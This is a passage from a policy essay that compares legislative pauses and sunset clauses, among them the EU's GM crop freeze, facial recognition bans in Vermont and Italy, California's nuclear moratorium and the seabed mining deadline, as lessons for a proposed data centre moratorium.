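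In *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations*, the Congressional Budget Office found that Congress provided $516 billion for 2024 to activities covered by 491 expired authorisations. That was more than a quarter of all the money Congress approves each year. The largest item was health care for veterans, whose authorisation had expired in 1998.

In these cases the expiry date has almost no consequences. Doctors still treat veterans, so legislators have no reason to spend time on a new authorisation, which could reopen old arguments. In *Delegation and Time* (2020), Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker argue that Congress should take reauthorisation more seriously, because agencies now rely on decades-old laws to deal with problems their drafters never considered. Regular renewal would give current members a say. The record of expired authorisations suggests that an expiry date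 alone won't get Congress to renew laws regularly. Something that members want to keep would also have to stop when the date passes.

If a moratorium set a date for Congress to pass AI laws but missing it had no consequences, members could ignore the date, just as they have ignored the one for veterans' health care.

### The case for temporary laws and the case against

Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) makes the best-known case for temporary laws. Congress often has to act before it knows much, particularly after an attack or a financial crisis. An expiry date gives it a chance to correct mistakes once it has better information. It also spreads the political burden of a law over several votes, which may make the first vote easier to win.

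Rebecca Kysar, a tax scholar, is more sceptical. Her objections, which Underhill and Ayres summarise, include the time that renewals take from other work and the disruption to people who have come to rely on a law. She also argues that legislators can use an approaching expiry date to get concessions from the groups that benefit from the law. They could also threaten to repeal a permanent law, but they would need a majority to do so, whereas an expiring law lapses if they delay its renewal.

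Kysar also objects that sunsets can hide what a law costs. Republicans set many of the 2017 tax cuts to expire after 2025, which cut the projected ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. In 2025 they made most of the expiring cuts permanent. In *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (2021), Mirit Eyal-Cohen argues that temporary laws can strengthen the inertia they are supposed to overcome. The Patriot Act partly supports this view, since Congress made most of its expiring powers permanent at the first deadline.

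The evidence on whether renewal debates improve scrutiny is thin. John Finn examined antiterrorism laws in *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010). Underhill and Ayres describe the benefits he found as modest, and note his point that renewal debates are not always public. Emily Berman was also doubtful in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013). Few legislators want to risk letting a security power lapse shortly before an attack, and the agencies that want to keep it hold most of the information about whether it works.

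American states tried expiry dates on a larger scale. Between 1976 and 1982, 36 states passed laws that scheduled agencies to close unless the legislature renewed them. By 1990 a dozen of these states had given up the reviews, according to a survey by Richard Kearney. They cited the cost, heavy lobbying, low public participation and the small number of agencies that actually closed.

In Israel, a vote to renew a law became mostly a test of whether the government had a majority. In 2003 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed a one-year law that stopped most Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza from gaining residency by marrying Israelis. The Knesset renewed it repeatedly until July 2021, when a vote ended in a 59–59 tie and the law lapsed. Likud, the largest opposition party, agreed with the law but voted against renewal to embarrass the new government. The Knesset passed a new version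 eight months later.

A lapse can also be deliberate. In 1999 Congress let the law on independent counsels, special prosecutors who investigated senior officials, expire. By then, investigations of presidents from both parties had turned many members of both parties against it, and opponents didn't have to win a majority for repeal. If the law had been permanent, it might have lasted for years because repealing it was nobody's priority.

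According to Underhill and Ayres, Yair Listokin has suggested combining expiry dates with penalty defaults. When a temporary law expired, a deliberately bad rule would replace it, giving legislators a strong reason to act before then. This would probably get their attention, but it would have the same weakness as the automatic spending cuts of 2013, because one party might find the bad rule tolerable.

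### Whether an expiry date wins votes

Politicians often use sunset clauses to win over doubters, as Armey and others did in 2001. Underhill and Ayres tested this tactic on 1,639 American adults recruited online in autumn 2019. Each person read about one proposed law, meant either to reduce drug overdose deaths or to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

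The experiment randomly varied the law's politics and its expiry terms. The liberal drug law, for example, would have legalised supervised sites where people could take drugs with medical help nearby, and the conservative one would have raised the penalties for possession. Some laws had no end date, some would expire after five years unless Congress renewed them, and the rest would expire after five years unless the federal health department certified that they had worked. People rated their support from 1 to 7.

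| Average support | No expiry date | Expires unless Congress renews it | Expires unless the health department certifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal law | 4.75 | 4.49 | 4.68 |
| Neutral law | 5.64 | 5.56 | 5.50 |
| Conservative law | 3.54 | 3.87 | 3.92 |

Across all the laws, an expiry date made no significant difference to support. It did raise support for the conservative laws by about a third of a point, mostly among liberals, but it did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal laws. The article's title refers to this imbalance, in which one side compromises and gets nothing in return.

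One explanation is that conservatives did not expect the laws to end. On the same seven-point scale, they rated the chance that Congress would keep an ineffective law with a sunset clause at 3.60 on average, compared with 2.93 among liberals. The history of the Patriot Act and the 2017 tax cuts partly supports that scepticism. But the researchers came up with this and several other explanations after seeing the results, and present them as ideas for further tests.

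The experiment's sample was also too small to give reliable results for liberals and conservatives separately, and both topics were ones that liberals tend to care about more. The participants were not legislators, who have more experience with sunset clauses. Even so, the result suggests that adding an end date to a data centre moratorium may win over few conservatives and could put off some existing supporters, who would prefer a lasting halt.

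Figures from Congress are more encouraging. Underhill and Ayres report that Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel studied a random sample of 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007–09. About 31% had some time limit, and 13% of these became law, compared with 5% of the permanent bills. After adjusting for other differences, Fagan and Bilgel estimated that a sunset clause raised a bill's chance of passing by about 60%, or by about 20% if the bill already had another time limit. The true effect could be smaller, because Congress may tend to put time limits on bills it expects to pass anyway, such as those that renew existing programmes.

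The two kinds of expiry date in the experiment also work differently after a law has passed. If a law lapses unless Congress renews it, every veto player gets another chance to block it. If it lapses unless an agency certifies that it works, the agency's finding can determine whether the law stays in force without another vote, although drafters can also require both certification and renewal.

Congress has also made the end of a prohibition depend on an official finding. In December 2010 it voted to repeal the ban on openly gay people serving in the military, but the repeal would take effect only 60 days after the president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff certified that the forces were ready. They did so in July 2011, and the ban ended on 20 September. Republicans had taken control of the House in January 2011, but they could not stop the repeal by refusing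 to schedule a vote, because it needed no further vote.

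## Pauses written to last until a new law: GM crops and facial recognition

Governments have occasionally tried pauses like the one the data centre moratorium would create, and three cases come closest. In 1999 several European governments said they would block new genetically modified (GM) crops until the European Union adopted labelling rules, which it did four years later. In 2020 Vermont barred its police from using facial recognition until the legislature authorised it, and the state has since passed one narrow exception. Italy suspended facial recognition cameras in public places in 2021, and its law came in 2026, mostly because of a different ban.

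### Europe's freeze on new GM crops

A company that wanted to sell a GM crop in the EU in the 1990s applied to one member country, which assessed the risks. If another country objected, the application went to a committee of national officials and then, if they could not agree, to ministers. Both groups needed a qualified majority of 62 out of 87 votes, which were divided among the 15 countries roughly by population. If ministers reached no decision within three months, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had to adopt its own proposal. The EU approved 18 GM products between 1994 and 1998.

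Food scandals unrelated to GM crops were damaging trust in regulators at the time. In 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. In the spring of 1999 dioxin, a toxic pollutant, got into Belgian chickens and eggs. The EU approved no more GM products after October 1998.

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg made the freeze a declared policy. According to edie's *EU*, a report from an environmental news service, they asked the Commission to propose a law that would guarantee the labelling and tracing of GM organisms and products made from them. They said they would use their powers to prevent new approvals for growing or selling GM products until the EU adopted the law. Together they held 30 votes, and 26 were enough to block a qualified majority.

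Six other governments signed a milder declaration with a much vaguer condition. They intended to approve no GM product until somebody demonstrated that it had no adverse effect on health or the environment. No test can rule out every possible harm, so a government could always say that the evidence was not good enough yet. The five governments' pause would end with an event that everyone could recognise.

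But the five governments could not enact the new law alone. Only the Commission could propose it, and both the European Parliament and a qualified majority of ministers then had to pass it. The five governments could therefore block the law as well as the approvals.

The Commission wanted approvals to resume and repeatedly expected that they soon would.

| Date | Hope for a restart | What happened |
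|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | People close to the talks expected a wait of about two years | The wait was almost five years |
| July 2000 | The Commission promised proposals by the end of the year | It published them in July 2001 |
| October 2001 | The Commission asked ministers to restart on the strength of its proposals | Ministers refused |
| October 2002 | A stricter directive on GM approvals took effect, which the Commission had expected to be enough | Governments went on waiting for the labelling rules |
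| After December 2002 | Ministers had agreed on the labelling rules, so the health commissioner, David Byrne, tried to prepare a restart | Six governments stopped him |

BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported that ministers at the October 2001 meeting insisted that the new rules had to be in force first. Biotech companies had offered to follow the stricter rules before they became law, but the offer did not help. When Byrne tried again, Germany, France, Greece, Belgium, Luxembourg and Austria objected that Parliament had not yet approved the rules, according to Just Food, a trade news site.

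Some governments added to the original condition. In December 2002 Denmark wanted the halt to continue until the EU had a law on liability for environmental damage from GM crops. A month later nine governments asked the EU to adopt rules for keeping GM and ordinary crops apart before it approved any GM seeds for planting. Margot Wallström, the environment commissioner, expected some of them to "take every chance to move the goal posts". The Commission responded to the request for separation rules with non-binding guidelines, and the EU adopted a general law on environmental liability in April 2004.

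The labelling and tracing regulations became law in September 2003 and applied from April 2004. That month ministers failed to agree on an application for a GM sweetcorn from the Swiss company Syngenta, and most of the five governments that had set the 1999 condition still opposed approval. The Commission approved the sweetcorn on its own authority on 19 May 2004.

The Commission already had the power to approve products under the old rules when ministers were split, and it had publicly conceded that the moratorium had no legal basis. It had held back because it did not want to overrule so many governments on such an unpopular subject. The new law mostly gave it a political reason to use that power.

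### Food scares, the halt and the trade complaint

The food scares would probably have led to some kind of labelling law even without the halt. The EU had required labels on food made from GM soya and maize since 1998, and the Commission had proposed a stricter approval directive early that year. The scares also caused the halt, so it is hard to separate their effects.

The halt probably did more to make the rules strict. They covered animal feed and products such as refined oils, in which laboratories may find no trace of the modified genes. Seed companies usually dislike such rules, but EuropaBio, their European association, praised the Commission's leadership on the issue in 2001. By then its members had gone three years without an approval, which gave them good reason to want the law.

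A trade complaint came too late to shape the labelling rules. The United States began its case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 13 May 2003, five months after ministers had agreed on the rules' main terms, and Canada and Argentina followed. The threat of a complaint may have had some earlier effect, because the Commission had been assuring Washington since 2000 that approvals would restart. The complaint probably had more effect on the restart itself, because a WTO panel was already examining the case in the spring of 2004 and the EU needed to show that the freeze was over.

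The panel reported in September 2006. According to a summary from InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, it found that five governments, the Commission or both had caused a general moratorium that nobody had formally adopted. The panel treated the halt as a decision to delay approvals, and WTO rules forbid undue delay. It also ruled against several countries' own bans on products the EU had already approved, because those countries had not based their bans on proper risk assessments.

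The halt doesn't seem to have made the EU legislate quickly. The Commission took 25 months to propose the law, and ministers and Parliament took another 26 to pass it. Much of the Commission's time went to ordinary drafting, which the five governments could do little to speed up.

### Vermont's police and one exception

Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, signed the facial recognition moratorium in October 2020, in a package of police reforms that followed the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis officer. It lasts until the state legislature approves police use (VTDigger, 2020), with an exception for uses allowed by the state's drone law. The act did not set a date or list what an authorising law must contain, so any law permitting police use would end the moratorium. Passing one would take a majority in each chamber and the governor's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override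 a veto.

The House was worried about facial recognition. Tom Burditt, then the Republican vice chair of the House Judiciary Committee, told VTDigger (2021) that it can be inaccurate and biased, and works less well on people of colour.

The ban stopped detectives from using the software to search phones and computers seized in child abuse investigations, as they had done for years. These devices can hold millions of images, which detectives then had to look through by hand. In February 2021 the attorney general, TJ Donovan, asked for an exception. Matthew Raymond, the detective who led the state's task force on these crimes, told legislators that the ban had made a yearlong backlog worse and that hundreds of children might be waiting for help.

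The bill became narrower in the legislature. The Vermont branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) feared that police would use the software to identify unknown faces, so legislators agreed to rule that out. Donovan's office also wanted the bill to cover murders, sexual assaults and kidnappings discovered during these cases, but House members planned to limit it to child exploitation.

In April a Senate committee backed the exception by 5 votes to 0. Under it, police could search only for a victim or suspect whose picture they already had, and only on devices they had legally seized. VTDigger (2021) reported that the ACLU and the state's public defenders did not oppose it. The bill became law that spring, about seven months after the moratorium began.

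Vermont does not appear to have passed a general authorisation since, and its legislature has been adding limits on police cameras. In October 2026 the town of Manchester was looking for alternatives to its licence plate cameras before a state ban on automatic plate readers took effect, according to VTDigger's *Manchester weighs Flock camera alternatives ahead of Vermont ban* (2026).

Virginia used a very similar condition and got a full law within about a year. In 2021 it barred local police from buying or using facial recognition unless a statute expressly authorised it. In 2022 it passed such a statute, with a list of permitted uses and a minimum accuracy of 98% in federal tests. Virginia had made no early exception for the most sympathetic cases, so its police still had a strong argument for a general law. But Republicans had won the governorship and the House of Delegates between the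 two laws, which may have mattered more.

In September 2026 members of Congress revived a plan to use this design for federal agencies. Their bill would bar federal biometric systems, which identify people by their faces or other physical traits, unless Congress explicitly authorised them (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

### Italy's ban with a date

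In April 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, rejected an Interior Ministry system that would have used live video to compare the faces of everyone who passed a camera with a police list. The Garante found that no law allowed this and warned that it could lead to mass surveillance.

That December Parliament suspended the installation and use of facial recognition cameras in places open to the public, by both authorities and private parties. The suspension would last until legislation on the subject came into force, or until 31 December 2023 at the latest. The European and Vermont halts had no such end date. If no law was in force by then, only the general rules on personal data would apply.

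From the start, the police could install and use the technology if the Garante gave a favourable opinion, and courts and prosecutors could do so without one. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition of Italian digital rights groups, explains that the ban applied most fully to private parties, such as the owner of a cinema or supermarket.

Parliament has extended the ban twice. In 2023 it moved the expiry date from the end of that year to the end of 2025. In early 2026 it moved the date to 31 December 2027, through an amendment to the annual decree that postpones various deadlines. Riccardo Magi, an opposition member from the small party +Europa, proposed the amendment. It passed some weeks after the previous expiry date, so the ban had apparently lapsed by then.

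Like supporters of the American assault-weapons ban in 2004, supporters of this ban needed a new vote each time, but they won theirs easily. The government had little reason to refuse, because the police already had their exception and one more date in a long decree attracted little attention. Because the extensions were easy, nobody had to write the promised law.

### The decree on police use

A different ban led to the Italian law of 2026. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has barred police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with a few exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack. A country can use these exceptions only if it has passed its own law setting up an authorisation system. This is also a pause that lasts until a law passes, but the people it held back included ministers who could write the law themselves. In September 2025 Italy's Parliament gave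 the government 12 months to write the law by decree.

The cabinet approved a draft in June 2026. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reports that the draft caused arguments among the governing parties and with the opposition, and that the EU sent a "reminder" before the government changed the text. The cabinet approved the final version on 4 August. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that the government published it on 15 September and that it took effect on 30 September.

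Police may now use real-time recognition to prevent a specific and serious threat, or to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking. A public prosecutor must authorise each use, for up to 15 days at a time. In an emergency, police can start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) explains that critics object to the prosecutor's role because an independent judge normally grants powers like these. Police do need a judge's approval to use the system to find a suspect in a criminal investigation.

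Police use of facial recognition after a crime caused a bigger dispute. The draft's explanatory notes, in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), describe a system for places or events with particular security needs. It could store the facial data, names and sometimes seat numbers of everyone who entered for up to seven days. If someone committed a crime, police could compare a suspect's face with the stored data.

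A submission to Parliament in July, *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), asked for the whole article to be deleted. The government kept the article but limited how police could use the data and strengthened the courts' role. According to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026), the final version rules out permanent archives of faces.

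Under the draft, police must delete data they collect without authorisation, unless they obtained it lawfully on "another legal basis". The Garante had backed the draft on the condition that the law define those cases, but the version that ministers approved in August still did not, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* reported.

### Whether the Italian ban has ended

Italy's ban on facial recognition was supposed to last until legislation on the subject came into force, and lawyers could argue that the decree on AI in police work now meets that condition. The coalition of digital rights groups describes the condition as a comprehensive law, but the 2021 text required only legislation on the matter. The explanatory notes describe the decree as the first comprehensive set of rules for AI in police work, but also as sector-specific, and it doesn't regulate supermarkets or cinemas.

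The more natural reading is that the suspension still covers private cameras until the end of 2027, because the 2021 clause named private parties and nobody has written rules for them. But a shop owner could argue that the new decree ended the ban. The draft's preamble does not settle the matter, because it cites more than 20 laws and regulations but not the 2021 decree that created the ban (Camera dei Deputati, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026). The data centre bill would avoid this kind of dispute by requiring the new law to end the moratorium expressly.

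### Costs, conditions and exceptions compared

| | European Union | Vermont | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release condition | A law on labelling and tracing | Any act that authorises police use | A law on the subject, or a fixed date |
| Who could meet it | The Commission, ministers and Parliament together | Both chambers and the governor | Parliament, or the government with its permission |
| Changes to the condition | Some governments asked for more laws | None | Parliament moved the date twice |
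| Exceptions | Products approved before the freeze | Child exploitation cases, and uses the drone law allows | Police with the Garante's approval, courts and prosecutors |
| First law | After 4 years and 3 months | After about 7 months, for one exception | After 4 years and 9 months, for police only |

These halts did little harm to the people who could end them. Europe's freeze hurt seed companies and American farmers, whose lost maize exports the U.S. government put at about $300 million a year, but neither group had a vote in the EU. European livestock farmers could have put more pressure on ministers, but they could still import the GM soya that the EU had approved in 1996. The governments opposed to GM crops therefore lost little by waiting and, as in the war-of-attrition model, had little reason to concede.

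Vermont's legislators did hear from someone the ban was hurting, and within months they let child abuse investigators use the software again. The exception was probably right, because a wrong match on a seized laptop wastes a detective's time but does not send police after a stranger. It also removed the best argument for writing general rules, and left the rest of the police with a much less moving case, as other programmes had after Congress ended the air traffic controllers' furloughs in 2013.

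An American data centre moratorium would probably put more pressure on legislators than any of these halts, because it would hurt some of their own voters and donors.

The European case suggests that a clearly worded condition for ending a pause helps, but has limits. Denmark and others asked for more laws as the labelling rules neared completion, and no wording could have stopped them, because they could vote as they chose on approvals. The extra demands didn't prolong the freeze because the Commission could approve products without a majority of ministers. Nobody would have a similar power under the data centre bill.

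### Whether the laws answered the original worries

Vermont has kept its ban for the uses where errors would do the most harm. This protects people, but it doesn't resolve the worry about biased and inaccurate software, and it leaves general rules unsettled. Virginia requires accuracy testing, though software that scores well in a test may still do poorly on blurred footage from a street camera.

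Italy now has the legal basis that the Garante found missing in 2021, with time limits and outside authorisation. But the worry was also about mass surveillance, and a system that stores the face of everyone who enters a stadium comes close to that, even if it deletes the data after a week. Antigone, an Italian prisoners' rights group, also objects that the decree would implement police exemptions in the AI Act that digital rights organisations had opposed.

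Europe's labelling law did what the five governments had asked for in 1999. Food needs a label if any ingredient is more than 0.9% GM, and many supermarkets stopped selling such food so they would not have to label it. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label, and most GM crops now reach European consumers through these products.

Labels did not settle whether farmers should grow GM crops. Ministers still split over nearly every application, and the Commission still approved imports by itself. Almost all the GM crops planted in the EU have been one insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the freeze. In 2015 the EU let each country ban GM crops from its own fields, and more than half did, including all five that had set the original condition.

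## Pauses that wait for another body: nuclear plants, seabed mining, whaling and virus research

In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a permanent method for disposing of their most radioactive waste. The legislature had no vote on that decision, whereas the five European governments that froze GM approvals could vote on the labelling law they were waiting for. Fifty years later the federal government has not approved one, and the ban is still in force.

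### California's condition

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for thousands of years. In the 1970s utilities kept it in pools of water beside their reactors, expecting that someone would soon reprocess it into new fuel or bury it. By 1976 neither was happening. That June California's voters rejected Proposition 15, a ballot measure that would have set tighter limits on nuclear power, and the legislature passed its own conditions the same year.

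The main condition is in the California Public Resources Code's *Section 25524.2* (2019). The California Energy Commission, a five-member state body that licenses large power plants, must find that a "demonstrated technology or means" of permanent disposal exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. It must then report the finding to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days, which can take many months because the count includes only days when the legislature meets. During the wait, either chamber can reject the finding by a majority vote of its members, giving its reasons. If the commission reconsiders and reaches the same conclusion, it must wait another 100 legislative days. This time, only a new statute can block the finding, so both chambers must agree and the governor can veto the bill.

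If legislators do nothing, the finding takes effect and the commission can license plants. The data centre bill has the opposite default. California's drafters also kept the technical test modest, since the commission can make its finding before a repository is open or even under construction. But a U.S. agency would still have to approve the disposal method, even if the deep repository Finland has built for spent fuel works perfectly.

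A companion section sets a similar condition for reprocessing spent fuel. The legislature exempted four reactors that were already in progress, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre.

### The Supreme Court's 1983 decision

Two utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978, arguing that federal law pre-empted, or overrode, the moratorium. A trial judge agreed, an appeals court did not, and in 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the moratorium.

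The Court first had to decide whether the case had come too early, because the Energy Commission might still make its finding. It ruled that the utilities could not be expected to wait. A nuclear plant took 12 to 14 years to plan, and PG&E had spent at least $10 million on one project before filing the first notice. No company would keep spending at that rate without knowing whether the state would ever license the plant, so the uncertainty stopped projects long before they reached the commission.

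The utilities mainly argued that Congress had reserved the regulation of nuclear safety for the federal government. The Court agreed, and said a state could not pause construction because of its own safety concerns. But Congress had left the states to decide whether they needed a new plant and whether it made economic sense. In 1976, a California Assembly committee had described the waste problem as "largely economic". Without a disposal site, storage pools might fill up and force reactors to close early, at great cost to customers. The Court accepted that the law's purpose was economic and declined to look for a hidden one.

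The utilities also pointed out that the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had decided to keep licensing reactors despite the waste problem. The justices answered that the NRC had found only that new plants were safe, not that they were economical, and that no federal rule forced anyone to build one. They also held that Congress had never meant to promote nuclear power regardless of other concerns.

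Congress had recently passed up a chance to end the moratorium. In 1982, while it was writing a law on nuclear waste, Senator James McClure of Idaho added wording that would have treated the new law as satisfying any state requirement for an approved disposal method. The Senate adopted the wording without debate. The House removed it, and the bill's House manager said this was to avoid pre-empting the states. The justices refused to read into the law a provision that Congress had considered and dropped.

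The result was unanimous and surprised many observers, according to *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983). Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens would also have let a state ban new plants over safety.

Two months later, the Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that a single chamber of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision, so a federal pause could not copy California's review step unchanged.

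### Why the federal government has not met it

The 1982 law required the federal government to start taking spent fuel from power plants by 1998. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study, and in 2002 it approved the site over the state's objection. Nevada kept fighting the project, and one of its senators, Harry Reid, led the Senate's Democrats from 2005. In 2010 the Obama administration tried to withdraw the site's licence application, and Congress then stopped funding the project.

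Neither the Energy Commission nor the NRC has ever made the finding, according to *AB 2647* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Natural Resources' analysis of a recent nuclear bill. The United States has no licensed repository for spent fuel from power plants. The deep disposal site in New Mexico accepts only waste from defence work.

California's moratorium put almost no pressure on the people who could end the impasse. Nevada's senators lost nothing when California went without new reactors. Even a direct penalty on the federal government has not worked. Utilities sued over the missed 1998 deadline, and the Treasury has paid them more than $10 billion in damages. The money comes from a permanent fund that needs no vote, so no committee has to find savings to cover it. Congress has therefore been able to leave the default unresolved for decades, much as it put off replacing the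 Medicare formula.

### Seven bills that failed in one committee

California's legislature can end the moratorium without federal action if a majority votes to repeal or amend the law and the governor signs the bill. Some members have been trying to do this since 2007.

| Year | What the bill would have done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Repeal the moratorium | Failed |
| 2008 | Replace it with conditions on earthquakes, cooling water and waste storage | Failed |
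| 2008 | Exempt the first plant to get an early site permit from the NRC | Failed |
| 2009 | The same exemption | Failed |
| 2023 | Exempt small modular reactors, of up to 300 megawatts each | Failed |
| 2025 | The same exemption | Died without a hearing |
| April 2026 | Exempt microreactors | Failed |

All seven bills stopped in the Assembly's Natural Resources Committee. Amanda Halter, an energy lawyer, said in the Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California* (2025) that groups such as the Sierra Club, which opposes nuclear power, have a lot of influence over which bills get out of committee. The full Assembly never voted on any of the seven, so nobody knows whether a majority would have passed one. The committee may be stricter than the full Assembly, and by stopping every bill it has kept the pause in place.

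An eighth bill became law after Lisa Calderon, a Democrat, amended it. It would have exempted reactor designs that the NRC had licensed since 2005, but days after the microreactor bill failed, she replaced the exemption with an order for a study. The Assembly passed it 71 to 1 in August, and the governor signed it on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026), a bill-tracking page. The Energy Commission must report by 1 January 2028 on whether new nuclear plants could meet the state's needs at a reasonable cost, and must recommend changes to the moratorium.

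The study addresses a side effect of the pause. When state agencies modelled how California could reach 100% clean electricity, they left out new nuclear plants because the law barred them, as Calderon complained in the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026). So for years the moratorium had discouraged the state from collecting some of the evidence it would need to decide whether to keep the ban. The new law lets agencies evaluate nuclear power despite the ban.

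### Whether the moratorium is working

Supporters do not regard 50 years without a finding as a failure. In the early days of nuclear power, federal officials promised that a disposal method would soon follow and let companies build plants in the meantime. Christie, in *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act*, an article for the Sierra Club, argues that California put the two steps back in the right order. Haakon Williams of the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, makes the same point in Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*, saying that the ban was always contingent on safe disposal, which still does not exist.

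The economic worry behind the law has also held up fairly well. California's utilities have paid billions of dollars towards a repository that does not exist. San Onofre closed in 2013, its spent fuel remains on the site, and dismantling the plant will cost more than $4.5 billion. Nobody can estimate the cost of handling a new plant's waste without knowing where the waste will go.

Critics answer that the moratorium does nothing about the waste California already has. The Breakthrough Institute's *Clarifying the Record on AB 2647* argues that spent fuel can be stored safely on site until a repository opens. The institute, which favours nuclear power, estimated in 2022 that the state could miss out on up to $12 billion of investment between 2020 and 2040. Supporters of the microreactor bill argued that legislators in 1976 expected a federal solution fairly soon, which would mean they did not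 intend a ban lasting half a century.

Much of this dispute is about what the law was for. It has worked as intended if its purpose was to stop anyone from building reactors without somewhere to put the waste. It has done nothing to get the federal government to find a site, though few of the people who wrote it can have expected one state to manage that. The law is harder to defend as a pause, because companies and voters had no way to bring about the event that would end it.

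California's ban on new reactors may also have harmed the state less than critics suggest, at least until recently. American companies built hardly any new reactors anywhere for three decades, because natural gas was cheap and electricity demand grew slowly. The ban blocked few plants that anyone wanted to build, so few people pushed to remove it.

### How other states got out

According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024), 16 states have restricted nuclear power since the 1970s. Many used a waste condition like California's. Others required a vote of the legislature or the public, and Minnesota banned new reactors outright. Six states have fully lifted their restrictions since 2016.

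| State | Old condition | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | A federal repository able to take all the state's spent fuel | Repealed in 2016, after 33 years |
| Kentucky | A federally approved means of disposal | Changed in 2017 to require a plan for storing the waste |
| Montana | Approval by the state's voters | Repealed in 2021 |
| West Virginia | A working national repository | Repealed in 2022 |
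| Illinois | A federally approved means of disposal | Eased in 2023 for reactors of up to 300 megawatts, then lifted in January 2026 |
| New Jersey | A disposal method approved by the NRC | Changed in April 2026 to require safe storage that meets NRC rules |

None of the six ended its pause by meeting the old condition. New Jersey's change is the most instructive because the state kept a waste condition but replaced the old one, which nobody could meet, with one that a company can meet by itself. Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026) describes the old requirement as outdated and impossible to satisfy.

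The states acted when the bans became expensive. Tomich (2026), in *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch*, reports that governors of both parties need more electricity, much of it for data centres, while federal money for wind and solar power is shrinking. Gallup found that 46% of Democrats favoured nuclear energy in 2025, up from 34% in 2016. This fits the war-of-attrition model, but the pressure had to reach legislators in the states with bans, who had not acted during decades of delay in Washington.

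Eight states still have statewide nuclear moratoriums, according to World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*. Massachusetts may be the next to lift its moratorium. Healy (2026) reported in *Power moves and penny pinches* that lawmakers there were considering doing so at the end of November 2026. In Hawaii, a state study concluded in December 2025 that the state should keep its ban, according to Kaufman (2026) in *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power*.

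### Nauru and the two-year clock

In seabed mining, a single government can set a deadline for the body everyone is waiting for. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), set up under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, has about 170 members and controls mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's waters. Companies want to collect nodules there that contain nickel, cobalt and other metals, and the ISA has issued contracts to explore for them. It has never adopted rules for commercial mining, so in practice none has taken place.

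The ISA's 36-member Council must adopt the rules by consensus, so any one member can block them. The governments that negotiated a 1994 agreement on seabed mining foresaw this and allowed a country whose company intends to apply for a mining contract to ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline while an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the application, using the Convention's general principles and whatever provisional rules it has.

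In the summer of 2021, Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, triggered a deadline of 9 July 2023. It was sponsoring a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm.

This default seems to penalize countries that want strict rules or no mining, because if they stall, mining might begin under hardly any rules. Its force depended on what the Council had to do with an application, which governments disputed. Some thought the wording required approval, while others argued that a duty to "consider" an application must include the power to refuse it. Nobody had settled whether provisional approval would let a company start mining or only hold its place until the rules were ready.

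The voting rules made the disagreement more serious. The Legal and Technical Commission, an expert body, normally reviews applications. If it recommends approval, the Council can refuse only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of the Council's voting groups. A fairly small number of countries could therefore get an application approved if the Commission backed it. Countries opposed to mining wanted the Council to be able to reject an application without such a majority, but others thought the agreement did not allow this.

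The date passed without a test because Nauru's company had not applied. The Council agreed that month that commercial mining should not begin before it had rules, and set itself a target of 2025, which it also missed. The original deadline did lead the Council to meet more often and produce longer drafts. But it also alarmed countries that had paid little attention to seabed mining, and by July 2025, 38 countries had called for a moratorium, a precautionary pause or a ban.

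Meanwhile, in March 2025, The Metals Company announced that it would instead apply for a permit from the United States, which has never joined the Convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits in April, and the company applied within days. It filed a new application in January 2026, after the responsible U.S. agency simplified its procedure. The ISA's members were still negotiating in 2026. Most of them regard mining under an American permit as a breach of international law, but they have little power to stop it, and they have lost the applicant whose plans had put them under pressure.

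Neither side had much reason to settle because the default was vague. Miners could hope that the Council would have to approve an application, and opponents could hope that it would not, so both could expect to do better without a compromise. By comparison, nobody disputes that the Treasury's power to borrow runs out.

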